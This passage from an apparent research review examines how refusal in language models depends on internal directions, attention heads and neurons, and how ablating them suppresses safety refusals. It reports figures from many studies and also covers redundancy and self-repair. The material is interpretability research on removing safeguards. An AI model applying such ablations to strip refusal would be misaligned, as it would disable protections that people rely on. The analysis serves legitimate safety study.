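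Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can change a model's output by deleting information about the input or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over the task. They tested it on GPT-2-small with sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as average ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They argue that the extra damage under the other methods is spoofing, because the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

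Optimal ablation doesn't transfer easily to refusal. If researchers fitted the constant on harmful requests alone, the best value in the example would be close to 8. The model would keep refusing, and the direction would look unimportant. Using the mean over harmful requests alone has the same problem. A constant fitted on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests would be a compromise between the values that suit each. It is also unclear whether deletion and spoofing can be separated here, since a low value along r may itself signal to later layers that a request is harmless.

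The choice of replacement also matters when researchers test whether one part of a model is sufficient by keeping that part and replacing everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was set to zero, but in only 3% when it was replaced with resampled values. Zeroing made the part look more sufficient than it was, because it also removed activity elsewhere in the model that worked against the prediction.

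For refusal, the most natural alternative to zero is the harmless average. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, add it back after the projection:

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·ν)

Here ν is the average activity on harmless prompts. In the example, every prompt would end up at 3. They tried this on ten models. The difference was clearest in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Setting the coordinate to zero made its output nonsense, while the corrected value gave coherent text. They inspected the activity and found that zeroing was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama-2.

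Arditi and colleagues compared projection with subtraction of the difference in means. Both cut refusals in Llama-3 8B to 1%, but the model's average prediction error on text it had written itself rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under projection and to 0.441 under subtraction. This may be because subtraction, as the last row of the table shows, moves harmful prompts to where harmless ones normally are but pushes harmless prompts to −2, outside the usual range of either group. Setting the component to zero seems to have worked acceptably in the transformers they tested, but the RWKV result shows that this needs checking in each new model.

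### What the direction might mean

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label. They say the direction's meaning is unclear, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" or have no simple interpretation. Removing the direction could stop a model from refusing harmful requests in any of these cases, so the ablation result doesn't show which is correct.

A side experiment by Arditi and colleagues supports the view that the direction represents something like harm. They ran prompts through the base versions of four models and compared the activity with the direction from the matching chat model. Activity on harmful prompts aligned with the direction much more than activity on harmless ones, about as strongly as in the chat models. Base models don't refuse requests in the normal sense, so the direction can hardly represent a decision to decline there. Arditi and colleagues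 suggest that refusal training uses a representation that already exists.

Reblitz-Richardson reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo-3. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the refusal direction of the finished model. That is above 0.070, the 95th percentile for comparable random directions, but far from a match. Noisy estimates don't explain the low figure, because each direction was almost identical when computed from different halves of the prompts. The two studies used different models and addressed slightly different questions. The other study tested whether the base model's activity varies along the chat model's direction, while Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the two models' directions coincide. A base model could vary along the chat direction even if its own main difference between the prompts lay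 along a different one.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared ordinary safety refusals with refusals they induced by instructing the model to decline every request, however harmless. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, even when the model was instructed to refuse them. The directions that controlled safety refusals did not fully control the induced ones, and neither did sets of up to five directions built from refusing and compliant answers to the same harmless questions.

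Joad and colleagues also found that removing the safety direction leaves many other refusals in place. Together, these findings make "declining" a poor description of what the direction represents. "Harm", or "decline because of harm", fits better. The word "single" also needs care, because Wang and colleagues found that several distinct directions gave comparable control over safety refusals. A successful ablation therefore identifies one direction that the behaviour depends on, but there may be others.

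### What removal can locate

The original experiment removes the direction at every layer, so it can't show where the direction matters. Arditi and colleagues took each direction from a particular layer and token, but only because that candidate came out best in their selection procedure. Suppose that attention heads in one layer write a value along r and neurons ten layers later read it. Removing r everywhere breaks this connection, but it would also break the connection if the writing and reading took place in other layers, or in many layers at once.

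The experiment doesn't identify which parts of the model write the direction either. Researchers find these by projecting each head's output onto r, which shows how much the head adds along it. Reblitz-Richardson did this in OLMo-3 and found that the largest contributor accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total specific contribution, and the top ten together for 45%. It took 67 heads to reach 80%, and the neurons supplied 38% of what the model wrote along the direction at the point of decision. So what looks like one component under ablation can be the combined output of dozens. These figures also don't show how the heads compute what they write, which a claim about implementing refusal would have to explain.

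Foo and Lee narrowed down the location of refusal by ablating a direction in one place at a time. They used models that attach a speech encoder to an existing language model, and asked whether refusal of spoken requests depends on a direction in the audio part or the language part. Their main dataset paired 588 harmful spoken requests with benign ones on the same subject. They fitted the direction on some categories of harm and tested it on four held-out categories, which is a harder test than using new prompts from familiar categories. After each projection they rescaled the activity to its original length, so a change in length cannot explain the effects.

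Removing a direction at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model lowered its refusal score G by 7.10, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.02. At the connection between the audio encoder and the language model, removing the direction fitted there changed G by only 0.013, and removing 16 directions together changed it by 0.14. The audio part still mattered, because setting the encoder's whole output to zero lowered G by 4.7. The small changes at the connection therefore show only that none of the directions tested there accounts for much of the effect.

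During spoken requests, Foo and Lee removed a direction that had been fitted on written requests using the language model alone. This had 99% of the effect of removing the audio direction, which suggests that the audio model inherited its refusal behaviour from the text model. The two directions were not identical (their cosine was 0.76), so finding one exact direction is evidently not necessary for a large effect.

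Foo and Lee also recorded each prompt's coordinate along the direction at the last position, removed the direction, and then added the recorded amount back at every position. On average this restored 95.0% of the lost score, while adding back a coordinate along a random direction restored none of it. High recovery is partly guaranteed, because the procedure returns the last position almost to its original state and G measures the next token at that position. Replacing the earlier positions' own values with the last position's value made little difference, which is more informative than the high recovery itself.

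The size of the main effect is less certain than its location. The benign requests came from templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands, so the direction could have captured that difference in form. With natural benign prompts from XSTest, the effect at the same layer shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, which is still far more than the 0.03 at an early layer. But one of the directions fitted between two sets of benign prompts had produced a slightly larger effect, 1.89, so the remaining effect is hard to attribute to harm with confidence. Foo and Lee describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harm.

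The effect also spans a broad range of layers. It peaked at 9.19 one layer later and was still about half that size near the end of the model. In the other four audio models, the largest effects also came from the middle and later layers of the language model.

### Models in which one direction was not enough

Reblitz-Richardson removed a single direction from three chat models and tested them on held-out harmful requests. Refusal fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The LessWrong replication found no genuine refusals left in the same Llama model after ablation, and Wang and colleagues also suppressed its refusals by removing one direction across the middle third of its layers. Reblitz-Richardson intervened at only one layer, which probably explains much of the difference, although the prompts and scoring also varied.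 The 47.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depends on more than one direction.

GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger exception. This open OpenAI model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives researchers more places to take a direction from. Reblitz-Richardson tried three. A direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of held-out refusals into coherent answers, and one from the last token of the reasoning turned none. A direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. Phrase matching alone would probably have counted most of those cases as successful removals, because incoherent text rarely contains refusal phrases such as apologies.

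Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction is a bottleneck for refusal in this model. Three failed candidates can't establish that, because a wider search might find one that works. The failures do show that success on the 13 original models doesn't guarantee success on a model that reasons first. One possible reason is that the written reasoning determines whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a request was harmful, the model refused all seven of the benign requests tested. If the model can refuse because of what it has already written, removing a direction from its internal activity may not prevent those refusals.

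## Removing neurons and attention heads

A refusal direction can be the joint output of dozens of heads and neurons, as Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3. Other researchers look for the individual heads or neurons that refusal depends on by switching off a few and counting how many refusals remain.

### Ranking, then removing

Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat (2023) has 1,024 attention heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2024) estimates that removing each head in turn and generating full answers would take about 850 GPU hours. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Studies therefore compute a quick importance score for every head or neuron, then remove only the highest scorers and measure refusal.

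The scores differ from study to study. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) scores each head by projecting its output at the last token onto the refusal direction, and reports that removing a small group of top-ranked heads is enough to defeat refusal. Other scores are based on changes in next-token probabilities, or on differences in activity between harmful and harmless prompts.

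The removal should then be tested on prompts that were not used for the ranking. Suppose that none of 1,024 heads affects refusal, but the measured change for each head varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The largest change will typically be about 10 points. That head would look important on the original prompts, but the effect would disappear on new ones.

Control heads or neurons should be drawn at random from the same layers as the selected ones, in the same numbers, because removing components at different depths has different effects. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that removing its selected heads lowered refusal more than removing random ones, but it plots a probe's score for refusal rather than a count of refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also concludes that its effects are not a generic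 result of removing heads, but in a Gemma model, removing the selected heads shifted the outcome in the opposite direction on safety prompts.

Some attention heads suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found such heads in reasoning models, and switching off a small share of them more than doubled the paper's refusal score. A ranking that ignores the direction of each head's effect can therefore mix heads that support refusal with heads that oppose it.

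### Attention heads

Zhou and colleagues scored a head h on a harmful request by how much its removal changes the model's next-token probabilities:

S(h) = Σ_t p(t) log [p(t) / p_h(t)]

The measure is again the KL divergence, where p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and p_h(t) is the probability with the head switched off. The rationale is that a safety-trained model almost always begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal, so a large change probably means a move towards compliance.

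The score doesn't show whether removing a head makes the model more likely to comply or only changes the wording of its refusal. Suppose the intact model begins with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1. If removing one head makes the two equally likely, that head scores 0.37. If removing another head splits the 0.9 evenly between "I" and "Sorry" and leaves "Sure" at 0.1, that head scores 0.62 and ranks higher, even though it affects only the wording of the refusal.

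Zhou and colleagues used a different score to rank heads over a whole collection of requests. They recorded last-layer activity on all the requests, found the main axes along which it varied, and measured how far those axes turned when they switched off a head. Their group search starts with the highest-scoring head, then repeatedly adds whichever head raises the score most, usually up to five heads. Finding three heads this way takes about 3,000 evaluations, compared with 178 million for trying every possible trio, but the search can miss heads that matter only in combination.

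Attention heads were switched off in two ways. One made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that its output was an average over them instead of a selection of particular tokens. The other scaled the head's output almost to zero. The table shows how many percentage points the share of harmful requests answered rose when groups of one to five heads were switched off in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, another chat model built on Llama-2.

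| Model and requests | Intervention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Malicious Instruct | Equal attention | 63 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| Llama-2, JailbreakBench | Equal attention | 58 | 65 | 68 | 62 | 63 |
| Llama-2, Malicious Instruct | Output near zero | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama-2, JailbreakBench | Output near zero | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna, Malicious Instruct | Equal attention | 13 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
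| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | Equal attention | 24 | 29 | 41 | 35 | 36 |
| Vicuna, Malicious Instruct | Output near zero | 11 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | Output near zero | 16 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In Llama-2, a single head accounts for most of the effect of equal attention. The effect peaks at three heads and then declines, because larger groups make the model produce nonsense, which is scored as not answering. Zhou and colleagues also switched off all 1,024 heads one at a time. Only a few mattered, and the same ones stood out in both collections of requests, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. For single heads, this sweep is a better control than a random sample, but it doesn't test groups of heads.

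The near-zero rows are harder to explain. If refusal depended on these heads' normal output, setting a head's output near zero should impair refusal at least as much as making its attention uniform. Zhou and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on a head picking out the harmful content, which an average fails to capture, and that redundancy in the network can hide the effect of removing a head's output. Another possibility is what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the averaged output gives later layers misleading information. We can't tell from these data which explanation is right, because the two interventions produced top-ten lists with very little overlap and so mostly tested different heads.

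The test conditions also limit what the result shows. The prompts used a plain question-and-answer layout, not the chat format in which Llama-2 learned to refuse. A response counted as an answer unless it was very short, repeated itself or contained a phrase from a list meant to catch refusals. Zhou and colleagues extended the list after reading the altered models' responses, which helps to avoid missing refusals. But the list includes words as common as "However", so some real answers were probably not counted.

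Zhou and colleagues also replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of its base model, and the hybrid was almost as safe as the chat model. So refusal training hardly needed to change the heads. This fits their conclusion that the important heads mainly extract features of the request, and it is evidence against the claim that they alone implement refusal.

The finding has not carried over to every model. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, removed the top-ranked heads from three other models and found refusal almost unchanged. Such a result may mean that refusal doesn't depend on any small group of heads, or only that the ranking picked the wrong ones. Dependence can also be partial. In a Qwen model, *How Alignment Routes* (2026) switched off a head that attends to politically sensitive words, which reduced but did not eliminate the contributions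 of five of the six later heads tested. The paper takes this as evidence that dependence is distributed, not that one head determines the response.

### Neurons

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, ranked neurons by recorded activity alone. They averaged each neuron's activity at the last token over 100 harmful prompts and over 100 harmless ones, then selected the 0.1% with the largest differences, which is about 460 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They left out neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt. Then they set the selected neurons' activity to zero and tested the model on 100 JailbreakBench requests.

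Refusal fell from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B. The paper also reports a run that selected neurons using just eight prompts of each kind.

| Model | Neurons from 100 + 100 prompts | Neurons from 8 + 8 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% → 34% | 43% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% → 47% | 58% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 34% | 89% → 5% |
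| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% → 18% | 73% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% → 12% | 97% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% → 58% | 93% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% → 2% | 83% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% → 8% | 66% → 5% |

The starting rates should match, because they come from unmodified models. Herring and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the smaller set of selection prompts, but those prompts can't affect a model from which nothing has been removed. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the prompt format or the scoring. Refusal fell substantially in every model in both runs, so we can be more confident that there is an effect than in any individual figure.

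The main run tested on prompts separate from those used for selection. As another check, Herring and colleagues repeated the procedure on the base versions of the models and found little change in refusal. This is a weak control because most base models hardly refuse anyway, so their refusal rates can't fall much. The rate for Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most, dropped from 35% to 21%. Herring and colleagues also compared their method with adding a steering vector, which damaged the text far more.

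The study did not remove random neurons for comparison, and this omission matters more because the selected neurons are concentrated in late layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the top 200 were in the last three of 16 layers. Neurons selected in the same way for naming capital cities were just as concentrated there (86.5%), so the ranking seems to favour late layers whatever the topic. A fair control would remove random neurons from the same layers. Late layers may also control little more than the opening words of a response, which is why Arditi and colleagues avoided them.

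The scores are another reason to suspect an effect on wording. Refusal rates, measured by a keyword classifier, fell by an average of 54 points in the four Llama models, but a judge model's score for harmful compliance rose by only 6%. In the Qwen models, refusal rates fell by an average of 67 points and the compliance score rose by 31%. Some of the lost refusals, especially in Llama, had probably turned into evasive or useless answers.

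*Perturbation Probing* (2026) removed 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B and found that almost all of the effect was on the wording of its refusals. The model complied with only three of 520 harmful requests. It typically stopped saying that it was unable to assist and instead said that the activity was illegal and unethical. A phrase list limited to first-person apologies would have wrongly shown a large loss of refusal.

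*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that single neurons gate refusal. Reliably ending refusal by changing one neuron would show that the change is enough to stop the model refusing the tested requests. It wouldn't show that activating the neuron is enough to produce refusal, or that the neuron makes the decision. The neuron might only pass on a judgement already made elsewhere in the model, or the change might disturb later layers in a way that no ordinary prompt does. If several neurons each had the same effect when changed alone, none of them could be called the gate.

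### Auditing the rankings

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether importance rankings find parts that matter. They ranked "neuron rows", the sets of weights that each produce one number in a layer's output. Llama-3.1-8B has almost 1.4 million of these rows, counting those in both the attention layers and the neuron blocks.

They first tested the methods on ordinary text rather than on refusal. They zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important and recorded perplexity, a measure of prediction error, which was 10.6 for the intact model. If a ranking is good, zeroing those rows should raise perplexity only a little. They also checked whether the rankings were stable by comparing those computed from 8 text samples with those computed from 128.

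| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 vs 128 samples | Perplexity after zeroing "unimportant" rows |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size × input activity (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activity | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Combined ranking | 0.945 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both estimate each row's contribution by tracing the model's output backwards through the network, and the combined ranking averages the two. Removing rows according to the two most stable rankings did by far the most damage. A ranking based on average activity is easy to reproduce because average activity barely depends on which texts one samples, but a row's activity doesn't reliably indicate how much it matters. Finding the same "refusal neurons" in repeated runs therefore shows that a method is consistent but doesn't establish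 that those neurons cause refusal.

Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would cause refusal. They scored each row by how much more it pushed the model towards compliance openers on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones, with a penalty for rows the model needs for ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows selected by the three tracing methods raised refusal of hate-related requests from 49% to between 82% and 85%. Refusal of the matched harmless requests stayed below 2%, but refusal of a harder set of harmless requests that sound harmful rose from about 30% to around 80%.

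They then zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, three times for each category of request. The table gives refusal rates after zeroing the rows selected by relevance propagation and after zeroing the random sets.

| Requests | Share of rows zeroed | Selected rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% |
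| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours the selected rows. Eswar and colleagues chose the best of 36 settings for those rows, apparently by scoring them on the test requests, and used the same setting for the random sets. But neighbouring settings usually scored within 10 to 20 points of the best, a smaller difference than the gaps of 46 to 77 points in the table. The medical and legal results are weaker evidence than the others, because zeroing 10% of the rows reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 51% to zero.

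Removing the random rows also lowered refusal of hate-related requests, from 49% in the intact model to 27%. Removing rows with high average activity lowered it further, to 12%, though these rows were chosen without regard to refusal. Herring and colleagues used no random control, so such general damage could also explain part of the effect they found. How much it explains is unknown, since they removed a much smaller share of the model.

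Relevance propagation and integrated gradients installed refusal through largely different rows. Eswar and colleagues divided the number of rows shared by the two methods' top 1% lists by the number of distinct rows in the lists combined, and found 3% to 6% overlap in every model and category. They describe this as three to six shared rows in every hundred, but if the lists are equally long, about six to eleven of every hundred rows in each list are shared. Random lists would share about one in every hundred. Which method worked better varied between models.

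These results make it hard to speak of "the" refusal neurons. If Eswar and colleagues had used only one of the two methods, they would have found a set of rows whose removal raises refusal on new prompts more than removing matched random rows does, but they would not have seen that a mostly different set has the same effect. They therefore don't claim that their rows are necessary or unique. Strictly, the rows are not refusal neurons, since the model refuses more without them. It is plausible, but only an inference, that the neurons whose removal ends refusal are equally interchangeable.

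Two sets of neurons can push activity along the same direction in the residual stream, so the different rows may still act through a single refusal direction. But their low overlap does show that random controls can't establish uniqueness, because almost any random set will miss the rows that matter, even when many different sets would work. To argue that one set is special, a study would have to test it against sets chosen by rival methods and find that those fail.

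## Redundancy and self-repair

Removing a component fairly tests whether refusal depends on it only if nothing else in the model can produce the refusal instead. Language models often have such alternatives, and some later components change their activity in ways that partly compensate when an earlier one is removed.

### When either of two components is enough

Suppose a harmful request activates two components, A and B, and either one is enough to make the model refuse. If a researcher removes only one, the model still refuses because of the other. The model stops refusing only when both are removed, so testing one component at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

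Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They contrast it with an AND gate, where both components must be active, and an ADDER gate, where the two contributions add up. In the table, each component of the ADDER gate contributes 1 to a refusal score.

| Arrangement | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
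|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| AND gate | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| ADDER gate | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 1 | Score 0 |

Removing one component at a time reveals both components of an AND gate, and both components of an ADDER gate if the measure is fine enough. If the model refuses whenever the score is above 0.5, a count of refusals doesn't change until both components are gone, so the ADDER gate looks exactly like an OR gate.

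Chen and colleagues show that removal tests can't fully recover OR gates but restoration tests can, so they recommend using both. In a restoration test, the researcher starts from a run in which both components are inactive and switches one back on. Restoring either component alone brings refusal back if the two form an OR gate, but not if they form an AND gate.

Removing components cumulatively identifies only one of two redundant components, and which one depends on the order of removal. Suppose either A or B is enough to produce refusal. Removing A first changes nothing, but with A still removed, B turns out to be necessary. Starting with B would identify A instead. Testing every pair would identify both, but the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat form 523,776 pairs, and these tests would still miss a set of three interchangeable heads.

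In this example, B is equally active whether or not A is present, which is parallel redundancy. In self-repair, B's activity changes when A is removed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes a similar distinction in terms from the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes act at once. In preemption, one cause acts, and a backup would have acted if the first had failed. Removing one component at a time does not reveal the redundancy in either case.

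Removing component A while holding component B at its activity from the intact run distinguishes redundancy from self-repair. If the model still refuses, B was already contributing enough to sustain refusal without A. If the model stops refusing, refusal after A's removal had depended on the change in B.

### Measuring self-repair

The direct effect of a component on a token's logit is the part of the logit that comes straight from what the component writes to the residual stream, with every other component's output held fixed. The total effect of an ablation is the full change in the logit when later components are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

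self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total change in the logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the component's own direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE is −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Measuring direct effects on the logits suits components that write to the output. A middle-layer component that marks a request as harmful may have almost no direct effect on the logit of "I" or "Sorry", because it acts through later layers. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation. Their results show that self-repair is common in language models, but not how much occurs when a refusal component is ablated.

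McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

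"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, which it calls the Hydra effect. Later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Other researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes self-repair, but this model was trained without dropout.

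Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual questions. They found self-repair after ablating many of the later-layer heads in several model families, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token, but it sometimes more than made up for the original loss.

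The first is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that pointed the same way as the rest of the vector makes it shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

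Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they measured it only on the tokens where each head mattered most and capped each value between 0% and 100%.

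Rescaling should affect some refusal scores more than others. Apart from fixed offsets, it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it changes the relative probabilities of opening words but hardly changes which word is most likely. A first-token score such as Foo and Lee's G could therefore understate the effect of an ablation, while rescaling would largely leave unchanged a count of refusals in the model's most likely responses.

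The second mechanism involves neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the self-repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often produced much of this effect, but which neurons did so varied between prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

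The counteraction can also be complete. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model in which a later part subtracts exactly what an earlier part adds. Removing the earlier part doesn't change the output because that part has no net effect even in ordinary runs, not because a backup replaces it.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components usually don't react to damage, although the term "self-repair" suggests they do. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set this signal to several levels between its value on a true statement and its value on a matching false one, rather than only removing it, and measured how much various later components contributed to the verdict at each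 level.

Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 later components the signal could reach changed roughly in proportion to it. A backup that switches on after a loss should instead stay at its normal level until the signal has weakened enough, and then rise. As the signal weakened, the contribution to the verdict rose in 52 of the 68 components and fell in the other 16. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 counterweights and conclude that an ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

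The evidence covers one task, with the answer read from a single token. Straight lines fitted to three levels predicted the levels in between fairly well, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might do so too. If refusal works in the same way, a late neuron that supports refusal after an ablation may suppress it in ordinary runs, in which case calling it a backup refusal neuron would describe the opposite of its normal role.

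The best-studied backups are in GPT-2-small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three heads do most of the name copying. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight other heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the change in their activity caused part of the repair. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

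These backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test from this task followed their straight-line rule, all as counterweights. Both papers report that later heads make up for the loss, but one describes this as a backup taking over and the other as a fixed relationship between components that always holds.

Gong and colleagues prove that if a backup is completely inactive in the intact model, no score computed for single components in that model can distinguish it from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based on the intact model. When they instead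 removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage. The method has less support elsewhere, because in twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, its scores agreed only weakly with the repair that Gong and colleagues measured directly (an average rank correlation of 0.12).

### Searching for refusal neurons in rounds

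Li and colleagues designed their search for refusal neurons with self-repair in mind. After finding a set of neurons, they disabled it and searched again to look for any neurons whose effect the first set had masked. They searched ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

Each round began with a probe trained on text prompts. Li and colleagues labelled the prompts by the model's behaviour, comparing harmful requests it had refused with harmless ones it had answered. They kept the 1,800 to 2,300 neurons per model that best separated the two groups, ranked them, and tested up to 500 by intervention.

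For each test, they replaced one neuron's activity with its average on safe prompts and measured the average drop in the probability of a refusal opener over 250 harmful requests. The replacement changed the length of the residual stream by less than 0.5% on average in every model, so little self-repair could have come from rescaling. They compared each effect with those of 300 control neurons from the same layers as the candidates, in matching proportions.

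Testing 500 neurons at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 25 false positives if none of them mattered. Li and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted neurons below 5%. They then fixed all the accepted neurons at their safe averages, retrained the probes on the altered model and repeated the search, for three rounds in total.

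The first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons eventually found in each model. The table shows how many neurons each round found and the effect of disabling all of them together, with GPT-4o judging refusals. Familiar prompts come from the same collections as the search prompts, and new prompts come from a different one. The last column is from a separate test on 472 direct requests for harmful help, averaged over eight conditions that varied the accompanying image.

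| Model | Neurons found in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Drop on familiar prompts (points) | Drop on new prompts (points) | Refusal left on direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34, 10, 4 | 33 | 21 | 6% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40, 1, 10 | 29.5 | 8 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76, 22, 7 | 21 | 16.5 | 13% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43, 21, 13 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60, 11, 11 | 21 | 15 | 45% |
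| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50, 55, 25 | 9 | 7.5 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50, 10, 13 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64, 29, 30 | 17.5 | 2 | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55, 26, 11 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67, 30, 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 90% |

Refusal fell in every model, including on new prompts. Li and colleagues did not disable random sets of the same size for comparison, but general damage is an unlikely explanation for the drop. Prediction error on ordinary instructions rose by at most 7.4%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models they tested.

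The drop in refusal varies greatly between sets of prompts. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusal fell by 21 points on familiar prompts but by 72 on direct requests. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues chose the direct requests from those that at least eight of the ten models refused, so the initial refusal rate was higher.

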